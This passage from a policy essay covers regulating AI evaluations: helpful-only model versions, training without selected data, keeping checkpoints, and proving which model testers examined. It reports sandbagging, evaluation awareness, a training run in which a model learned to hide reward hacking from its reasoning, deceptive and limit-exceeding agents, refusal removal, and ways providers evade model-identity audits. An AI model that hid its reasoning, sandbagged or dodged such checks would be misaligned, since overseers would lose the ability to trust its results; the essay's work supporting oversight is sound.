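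The helpful-only version's score also doesn't give an exact upper limit on misuse. It probably overstates what most attackers, such as ordinary users with a clever prompt, could get from the model, because a trick that gets past refusals can also make the model's answers worse. OpenAI measures this loss of ability when it rates the severity of such tricks. The score may understate what a well-funded group with stolen weights could get, because the group could train the model further in a dangerous subject and make it more capable than the helpful-only version.

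Removing refusals also doesn't make up for a weak test. Anthropic ran the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on simulated influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated people, and the test appears to have become too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. To get a clearer answer, a regulator would have to require a better test, because using another version of the model wouldn't help.

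### Letting evaluators fine-tune the model themselves

If refusals are easy to train away, a regulator might not need developers to supply a helpful-only version. Evaluators could remove the refusals from the released model themselves. The developer would then have no chance to weaken the version being tested, and developers that don't already have a helpful-only version would not have to make one.

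The gpt-oss study is the best evidence that this can work. Wallace and colleagues wanted to find the worst anyone could do with the model once its weights were public. They imagined a skilled attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but could spend, for example, a seven-figure dollar sum on computing to modify it. As that attacker might, they removed the refusals and then trained the model further, in one case on biology and in another on cybersecurity. The biology-trained model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one biology test and worse on all the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

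OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field. OpenAI then published the ordinary weights and kept the modified ones private. The team also found that another public model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They had not fine-tuned the rival models, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities.

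The conclusion applies only to that model in 2025. OpenAI now treats Astra as High in biology, and the same exercise on a more capable open-weight model could easily end differently. The study's method is more useful than its conclusion, particularly for open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights once a company has published them, so the test has to happen before release, and a regulator has good reason to require it. After release, a duty to share a helpful-only version adds little, because evaluators can make their own.

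An external evaluator would find the method harder to use on a model that stays on the company's servers. The OpenAI team had the weights, a nearly finished copy and the same training tools that the company uses for its own reasoning models. An external evaluator would need time, and either the weights or a training service that let it remove refusals. In the 2025 survey, the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, and Google's longest was between three and five. An evaluator that spent half of that time removing refusals would have little left for testing.

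Evaluators who remove the refusal training themselves might also damage the model's abilities, because they have less experience with it, and then report a low score. Readers could not tell this damage from a real lack of ability. If five evaluators each did the work separately, they would be testing five slightly different models. The developer knows the model best and has to do the work only once. For closed models, fine-tuning by evaluators is a useful check on the developer's version, but a poor replacement for it.

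This supports requiring any developer that has a helpful-only version of a highly capable model to share it. The case for requiring developers to create one is narrower, and is strongest when the released model refuses long tasks or work with human experts, so that nobody can estimate its ability by adjusting the scores. A developer that would rather not make the version could give evaluators the access, tools and extra weeks they need to make one. If the model rarely refuses the relevant tests, as with three of the four biology tests for gpt-oss, the regulator would learn little from either step.

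### How to tell whether a supplied version is good enough

A developer could comply with either duty and still supply a model version that is useless for testing, more likely through haste than on purpose. An evaluator can check for several signs of this, but most of the checks also require access to the released model.

The most obvious sign that a version still has refusal training is that it refuses. Evaluators should also count partial answers that leave out the dangerous part, because developers train models to give those too. OpenAI counts both when it adjusts Astra's scores. Evaluators should also ask to see the model's written reasoning, because Anthropic found plans to hold back in Mythos 5's reasoning. The questions should come from the tests of dangerous capabilities themselves, because a version that answers every mildly sensitive question may still avoid the most dangerous ones.

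The evaluator should then give both versions harmless tests in the same subject. Neither version has a reason to refuse these, so if the helpful-only version does consistently worse, it has lost some ability, and its scores on the dangerous tests are probably too low as well. On OpenAI's protein test, for example, the helpful-only Astra scored a little lower than the ordinary model, which could be chance or a slight loss of ability. OpenAI sensibly reported the higher score. The same gap on ten tests would be unlikely to be chance. General science questions are less useful, because a model can lose some of its knowledge of virology without losing its knowledge of physics.

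The age of the helpful-only version also matters. If the developer split it off early, the released model may have improved since then. The developer should identify the checkpoint the helpful-only version started from and describe the training that came afterwards. Even a careful company can leave this unclear. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran all of its main risk evaluations on the final snapshot, but a few pages later it explains that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second statement is more specific and presumably correct, but a regulator shouldn't have to guess which version produced a score.

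The most demanding check is to fine-tune the supplied version briefly and test it again. A large jump after very little training would suggest that the version already had the ability but hadn't shown it. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the models' hidden abilities. A small rise is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned something new, as gpt-oss did from its extra biology training. The evaluator can give the released model the same brief training and see whether it gains as much.

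If a version fails these checks, the developer should have to fix it or let the evaluator try. If there isn't time for either before release, the regulator can apply the rule OpenAI uses for refused questions and assume that the model has the dangerous ability until a better test shows that it doesn't. This gives the developer a reason to supply a good version, because a poor one would no longer help it get a low score.

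## Requiring a model trained without selected data

Testers can use a helpful-only version to measure what a model can do, but to find out which training data gave it a particular ability, they need to compare it with a data-ablated model, which is trained without the data in question. A regulator should rarely require one at full size, because the developer would have to repeat most of the training, and the result would seldom determine whether the model is safe to release. Smaller experiments cost much less, and a regulator could reasonably require them from a developer that relies on data filtering as a safeguard.

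### How the comparison works

The method resembles a drug trial with a placebo group. The model trained without the selected data should match the original in design, amount of training and post-training, so that any difference in behaviour is probably due to the missing data.

Removing documents also leaves the second model with less training data, which alone might make it perform worse. Researchers therefore replace what they remove. For Anthropic's experiments with data about weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The second model then trains on slightly more of everything else, which is a smaller problem than a shortage of data.

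Both models need the same post-training, because a difference in post-training can hide or reverse the effect of leaving out the data. For example, if only one model learns to refuse questions about viruses, regulators can't use the two models' scores on those questions to measure the effect of the virology papers.

### Why the result can mislead

Two training runs on identical data still produce slightly different models, because a number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained 45 small models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most of the runs developed in much the same way, but a few were outliers. If one model in a comparison were an outlier, a tester could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

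Chance affects a single test score more than an average of many. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results from a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose last 10% of training was run three times, each time on a different sample of text. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, but the score on one test of common sense ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that, for a 3-billion-parameter model, the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three random seeds. A single run could therefore have shown either harm or benefit. Regulators usually care about one particular dangerous ability, so they should expect this kind of noise and ask for training runs with several seeds.

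Filters also make mistakes, and it's hard to predict how many. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognising documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their labelled examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller model. When they added Sonnet as a second check, this filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect their labelled examples, which AI models wrote, didn't resemble real training documents closely enough.

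Even a small amount of data that the developer fails to remove can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A model may also work out facts it has never read. If it knows how viruses generally enter cells, it may be able to infer something about a particular virus even if the developer removed the papers about that virus.

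For these reasons, a large drop in a score is easier to interpret than no drop. If several filtered models do much worse than the unfiltered model on virology but equally well on everything else, the missing papers probably mattered. If they do just as well on virology, the papers may have been unimportant, the filter may have missed some, or the models may have inferred the answers. Testers can search the remaining data for answers the filter missed, but inference is harder to rule out.

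### Experiments on dangerous knowledge

The most thorough public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and for some of the models they removed documents related to biological threats from the data. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from 24,453 biology documents. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless.

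They tested the models on questions that measure related but harmless knowledge. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by chance, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version of the test, in which they never saw the options side by side. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

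O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with web search could find such passages by itself, so a low score without search may be falsely reassuring. O'Brien later warned about this in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, adding that companies may be treating filtering as more robust than it is.

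Anthropic's result was much weaker. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced performance on weapons questions by 33%, but this counts only performance above the 25% that guessing would score. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. The model kept its abilities in most other subjects, although the results in mathematics were noisy. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance on weapons questions, the experiment is a poor guide to how filtering would affect a model that scores well on them.

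How a developer filters training data can matter as much as which subject is filtered out. Rathi and Radford filtered medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For some models they removed whole medical documents, and for others only the medical tokens within documents. At the largest size, the model trained without the documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained without the tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Either method would satisfy an order to train a model "without medical data", so a regulator would have to specify the filtering method as well as the subject.

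None of these was a full-scale experiment on a leading commercial model. Anthropic described its models only as "medium" in size, and the others had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Developers do filter data for products. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further in biology, it beat human experts on one test, but without an unfiltered version to compare it with, it's impossible to tell how much harder the filter had made that. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this kind of research but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

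### Experiments on text about AI

Training data may also affect how a model tends to behave. Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or rebel, and a model trained on enough of it might learn to act that way. The researcher Alex Turner called this idea "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

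The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving the developer or avoiding shutdown. They had based the added documents on the scenarios drawn from articles, so those drawn from textbooks are a fairer test. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
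|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. Adding bad examples had a small effect, which didn't carry over. Removing the discussion of AI helped, but the filter took out general writing about AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

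After post-training, the model with good examples still did best, choosing the misaligned option 9% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples had been slightly worse than the ordinary one before post-training, but now behaved better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. A regulator that compared only the base models would have wrongly concluded that the bad examples made the finished model worse.

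Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because of the expense. Their margins of error reflect how much the answers changed when they reworded the prompts, but not how much training with another seed would have changed them. The fall from 40% to 6% is probably too large to be chance, but a difference of six points could be. Choosing between two options is also much simpler than the long tasks on which testers worry about deception, which models of this size can't do.

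Data ablation may work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025 in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that a model can learn a specific scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness from almost any text. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the evidence so far fairly well.

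The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a similar design for testing whether a machine is conscious. A model trained on what people write about their inner lives can imitate it, so its statements about its own experience are weak evidence of consciousness. Schneider and Turner would test a system that had no access to such writing and see whether it produced ideas about inner experience by itself. Filtering out this writing would be extremely difficult, because people mention their thoughts and feelings in almost every kind of text.

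### An accidental comparison at Google

The same reasoning applies when two runs differ in training method rather than data. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This was supposed to discourage reward hacking, but the model could also avoid the penalty by not mentioning it in its reasoning.

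According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run. But features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

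A tester who had read only the final model's reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating and might have thought the model had improved. The second run makes the penalty a convincing explanation, because without that run the change could have been an ordinary effect of longer training. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon. But Google already had both runs, and a regulator could have obtained the same evidence if Google had been required to share them.

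### When a regulator needs to know the cause

If a helpful-only version can help someone design a pathogen, a regulator has reason to act regardless of which training documents gave it that ability. The source matters mainly when a developer presents data filtering as a safeguard, particularly for a model whose weights it plans to publish, or when testers find an unwanted behaviour and the developer needs to know what to change in the next model.

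Even for a filtering claim, evaluators often don't need a second model. They can try to teach the filtered model the missing subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A larger model would need more computing power, but far less than a new training run. This test shows roughly how much work an attacker would have to do, which is more useful for deciding whether to release the model than knowing how much of that work is due to the filter. Evaluators should also let the model search for the missing information, since filtering doesn't prevent that.

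If the regulator still needs a comparison, it has four ways to get one.

### Repeating the full training run

A full rerun gives the most direct evidence about the released model, because the second model has the same size, design and post-training. A large difference on the relevant tests and none on others would be good evidence that the missing data was responsible, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because almost nobody could afford to repeat the run with several seeds. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time for each of their models, which were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones.

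If the developer releases a filtered model, the comparison also needs a model trained on the dangerous material. A duty to create that model would force the developer to make a more dangerous model than any it had planned.

Regulators should require a developer to repeat the full training run without the selected data only if the result would change a major decision, smaller models could not show the behaviour at all, and direct tests of the released model had failed to settle the question. These conditions will rarely all hold. If a developer has already trained models both with and without the data, the regulator should ask to see both, but that requires only a duty to share them.

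### Training smaller proxy models

Proxy models make it possible to repeat the comparison with several seeds and filters. The best evidence that the results carry over to the full-size model comes from experiments at a range of sizes. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

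That trend may not extend to the largest models. Larger models may learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, and they are probably better at inferring what was removed. Some abilities also don't appear in small models at all. When Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions to their smaller models, even the unfiltered ones did too badly for the comparison to be useful. A proxy is therefore valid only for tasks on which its unfiltered version scores well above chance. Anthropic's models barely met that condition, scoring 33.7% where chance was 25%.

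A regulator could conclude from a good set of proxies that a kind of data contributes to an ability and that filtering it is likely to help in the full-size model too. The regulator could not use the proxies to predict the released model's score, or conclude that a filter made a large model safe because it worked on a small one. The evidence is stronger if the effect holds or grows across at least three model sizes, and if the developer trains the proxies with the same data sources and a similar post-training process as the released model.

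Requiring developers to create a special model version is most reasonable here. If the developer of a highly capable model relies on filtering training data to justify weaker safeguards elsewhere, it should have to show in a controlled comparison that the filter works. The regulator should agree on the model sizes, random seeds, filter and tests with the developer before training starts. It should also require the results of every run, since the developer could otherwise report only the pair of models that looked best. A developer that has already done such experiments, as Anthropic has, should only have to share them. A developer that makes no claim about filtering would have little to prove, so time would be better spent testing its released and helpful-only versions.

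### Continuing from a checkpoint

A developer can also take a checkpoint saved near the end of training, finish training it once with the data in question and once without, and compare the results. Both models start from the same weights, which removes most of the differences caused by the random seed, and the developer repeats only a small part of the training.

Tice and colleagues used this method to add their documents about well-behaved AI during the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. For this kind of data, adding documents late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Before post-training, though, adding them late had a larger effect, so a late experiment can exaggerate how much the same text matters when it is mixed into the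 whole dataset.

The method's main weakness is that it can't remove what the model has already learned. If the first half of training included thousands of virology papers, leaving such papers out of the last tenth will show very little about their effect. A regulator could use the result to judge a dataset the developer added late, such as a collection of scientific papers or code, but not the pretraining data as a whole.

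Regulators would be justified in requiring a model trained without selected data when testers see a worrying change between two checkpoints and suspect a particular dataset used between them. The developer can then repeat the training between those checkpoints without that dataset. This takes much less work than a full rerun, but it is possible only if the earlier checkpoint still exists.

### Making knowledge removable

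The remaining option is to train one model so that the developer can later switch off part of what it knows. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea by controlling which of a model's weights could learn from which data. Roland and colleagues built on this with GRAM, which adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but most of the learning happens in the module. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

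In a test on children's stories, GRAM came close to matching real data filtering. On one topic the researchers wanted to remove, a model trained without those stories did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, compared with 61% for the GRAM model with that topic's module turned off. A more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced a model that could run with any of 16 combinations of these modules, and turning a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data.

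The method is still experimental. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work, nobody has tested it at the scale of the most advanced models, and Anthropic hasn't used it in any Claude product. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed real tasks. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that two related methods needed more computing power than a weak data filter to get a similar result when removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

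If a developer released a model built this way, testers could switch a module off and on in the same model that customers use, with no second training run and no differences between seeds. They could learn how much the model relies on that module, but not exactly what the model would have been like without the data, because in the 800-million-parameter experiment Roland and colleagues also let the general weights learn from half of the sensitive batches. A low score with the module off is good evidence that the switch works, but a high score could mean that the knowledge had spread into the rest of the model.

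A regulator shouldn't require developers to build models this way yet, since that would dictate product design based on small experiments. Developers also couldn't apply GRAM to an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a possible way around this for models made up of many specialised parts, called experts. The method freezes the parts that the whole model shares and retrains the experts, so that hazardous knowledge moves into a few that the developer can remove. If that works on large models, a creation duty would become much easier to meet. In the meantime, a developer that uses removable modules should have to give testers the model with each relevant module on and off. This would be a sharing duty and would take the developer almost no extra work.

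## Keeping earlier checkpoints and proving which model was tested

A developer can repeat part of a training run only if it kept the checkpoint where that part began. It also has to keep the exact versions that testers examined, or nobody can later confirm which model a test result describes. One rule could require developers to keep both. The case for such a rule is strongest for the released model and the tested versions, because there are few of them and most later checks depend on them. A few other checkpoints are also worth keeping, but the developer can delete most of the rest.

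### What earlier checkpoints show

Much of the public evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes checkpoints from each stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared four checkpoints each of the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models to find out when a model starts to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

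They first recorded the numbers each model computes internally while it reads a prompt. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and measured the average difference in these numbers between the two. They then checked whether the same difference separated real user conversations from questions in published tests. It did so to some extent in the base models. The separation improved after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, and changed little after that.

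They also had another model, GPT-5.4, check 3,000 answers from each checkpoint for signs that that checkpoint thought it was being tested. The table shows the share of answers with any such sign.

| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| After training on example answers | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.50% | 3.83% |
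| Finished reasoning model | 3.23% | 6.10% |

The relative increase was largest in the first stage of post-training, but nearly all of it came from answers that GPT-5.4 rated as weak or ambiguous signs. Clear signs were rarer in the finished 32-billion-parameter model (0.13%) than in its base model (0.53%). The internal measurements also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. A regulator that asks when a model became aware of being tested should therefore specify what counts as awareness, because the answer can depend on the measure.

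A model that rarely mentions being tested can still behave differently when it is monitored. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examined such a model before and after reinforcement learning. By one measure, it mentioned being in a test in at most 1% of episodes at either checkpoint, compared with 6% to 23% for an untrained base model and a control model. A tester who compared the checkpoints only on this measure would have seen no cause for concern.

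Checkpoints are most useful when a behaviour changes sharply between two of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user's view, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 during training on preferred answers and stayed high afterwards. The researchers went back to the checkpoint before that stage and trained it separately on two parts of the data, each with 125,000 pairs of answers. In one part, a large model had written the better answer and a very small model the worse one. In the other, a GPT model had judged the answers. The first part produced more sycophancy than the second. As the title indicates, the data was neutral in content, so reading it would probably not have revealed the cause.

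Comparing checkpoints can also show that a training stage did not cause a weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether four Olmo 3 post-training checkpoints gave less credit to sources with flawed evidence, using about 7,680 trials per checkpoint. Scores for noticing incoherent methods dipped from 0.44 to 0.39 and then rose to 0.61, while scores for noticing invented statistics started at 0.02 and only reached 0.06. The difficulty with invented statistics was already present at the first checkpoint, so the later stages did not cause it. The study did not test the base model, so the difficulty could have come from pretraining or from the first stage of post-training.

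These studies used small models, and each compared only a few checkpoints from the ends of training stages. They provide limited evidence about the largest commercial models, but they also suggest that a rule requiring developers to keep checkpoints could be useful without covering hundreds of them.

### Investigating an incident after release

After an incident, the first thing to examine is the record of what the model did. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was investigating four incidents in which a misconfigured test environment had connected Claude to the open internet. The company scanned its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search required no old checkpoints, and it found those four incidents again, but no others as serious.

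Transcripts can't show what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced that question after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents went beyond the limits of its cybersecurity tests in 10 of 122 runs. AISI identified 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In October, it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed the scenario with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

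AISI could run that experiment because the model was only a few months old and still available. If an incident is discovered after a developer has withdrawn the model, investigators can run such an experiment only if somebody kept the model. If they also had earlier checkpoints, they could trace when the behaviour appeared.

### When testers get an early snapshot

External evaluators often test a model before the developer has finished training it. In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it, even internally. The company thought this happened mainly because the snapshot too readily obeyed harmful standing instructions, a fault Anthropic later reduced.

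Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It concluded from its own tests of similar scenarios that the finished model behaved roughly like others already in use. That may well be right, but Anthropic itself thought the fault did not explain all of the findings, and readers can't tell how much of Apollo's warning still applied. Repeating Apollo's tests on the finished model would have been the obvious way to find out.

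The early version of Claude Mythos Preview made the model look less dangerous than a later one did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, already described the model as a step up from its predecessors. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed one simulated attack on a computer network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

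Both versions had the same name, which confused the public debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the early version was about as good at cybersecurity tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating were relying on results from the early version.

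In other cases, nobody has published enough to tell whether the difference between the tested and released models mattered. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 never sabotaged safety research in AISI's tests, but often refused to do some of it. The released model may behave the same way, or the last weeks of training may have changed how often it refuses.

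Regulators should allow testing on early checkpoints, because it gives the developer time to fix what testers find. But they should require the developer to identify the checkpoint tested and let the evaluator repeat the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release. This is practical. OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and launch candidates of GPT-5, and xAI reported releasing the same version of Grok-4 that its evaluators had tested last, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

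### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic voluntarily promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons included future research on old models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It called the promise a small, low-cost first step.

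In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic kept it available anyway, but The Decoder described this as an exception and noted that the company has made no similar commitment for future models. An old model can therefore be stored safely while outsiders have no way to test it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need lasting access to the same model, even after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat their tests independently.

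The promise also leaves out most of what an investigator would want. It doesn't cover intermediate checkpoints, and it covers a helpful-only version only if Anthropic counts testing as significant internal use. Anthropic could withdraw the promise, and it ends if the company shuts down. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that the company could arrange for others to take over the weights if it closed. A legal duty could fill all of these gaps.

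### How a tester can get the wrong model

A tester usually sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers and sees only the answers. An engineer may have loaded the wrong checkpoint, or the developer may update the model during the tests. Staff may also use one name for two versions, as happened with Mythos Preview.

Deliberate substitution is a known problem among companies that resell access to models. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit in which 45.83% of the services advertising leading models failed a model identity check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could avoid detection by using a compressed copy of the right model, swapping models for only some requests, or recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Carmakers have similarly used software that recognises emissions tests.

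These resellers wanted to save money, and the audit is not evidence that AI developers deceive safety testers. A developer that did deceive them would have a different motive, which matters when choosing a check. For example, *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to verify a provider's computations while keeping the weights secret from the auditor. But it assumes that a cheating provider is trying to cut costs or overcharge, and cheats on at least 10% of requests. A developer hiding a dangerous ability might accept higher costs and cheat on only a few questions.

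### Recording a hash before testing

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If one number in a model's weights changes, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The code doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can safely share it with outsiders.

Before testing starts, the developer should calculate a hash of the model's weights and give it to the evaluator and the regulator. It should do the same for anything else that affects the answers, such as the standing instructions, the filters and the software that runs the model. When it releases the model, it should calculate the hashes again. If they match, the released files are the ones it registered. If they don't, the developer has to explain what changed.

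Two hashes can differ even when the models don't differ in any important way, because saving the same weights in a more compact format changes the hash. A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. A developer could still register one file and run another during the tests, so some other check has to connect the registered file to the answers the evaluator received.

A hash also cannot show that a helpful-only version represents the released model. The two have different weights and therefore different hashes, so the evaluator still has to compare their abilities on harmless tests.

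### Keeping a sealed copy

A hash is of little use in a later dispute if the file no longer exists, so the developer should keep an encrypted copy of each version it registers, together with the software needed to run it. Drug manufacturers keep samples of the batches they sell for similar reasons.

In a dispute, an inspector can check that the copy still has the registered hash, then rerun the original tests to see whether the results are similar. They won't be identical, because language models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues found that even with this randomness switched off, commercial services running the same open model never gave exactly the same answers as the researchers' own copy on 100 prompts. Very different results would suggest that the evaluator tested something else, but similar results wouldn't rule out a closely related version.

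### Comparing answers to shared prompts

An evaluator who has a trusted copy of a model can also give the same prompts to that copy and the model under test, then compare the answers. Of the four checks, only this one needs nothing more from the developer than ordinary access. It works well when the two models are very different but can fail when they are similar. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models' answers from those of compressed copies of the same models, and the classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name doesn't help either, because the provider can instruct it to give another one.

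Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The audit adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest services in no more than 6.9% of simulated audits. When 10% of the answers came from another model, it detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups.

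In one of the set-ups most like a safety test, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The audit never detected the substitute when it wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. An evaluator who received the wrong version for the whole test would have more evidence, but two checkpoints a few weeks apart may be at least as hard to distinguish as these two releases.

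*CertClaim* (2026) points out that many tests also raise false alarms when an honest provider changes its settings, by registering the change as a different model. To reduce this problem, *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) recommends collecting the comparison answers at the same time and with the same settings, and starting again after any update. Evaluators should also make the shared prompts look like the rest of the test, because a provider that recognises them could send them to the genuine model, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns.

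A regulator can make the comparison much stronger than a customer could, because it can require the developer to fix the settings and supply log probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model. Cai and colleagues found that these give a much clearer signal than the text alone, although differences in hardware and software also affect them. The evaluator also needs the genuine model for comparison, and can use the sealed copy.

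### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can use a secret key built into the chip to sign a statement of what software is running there. This process, called attestation, can link the registered file to the evaluator's results.

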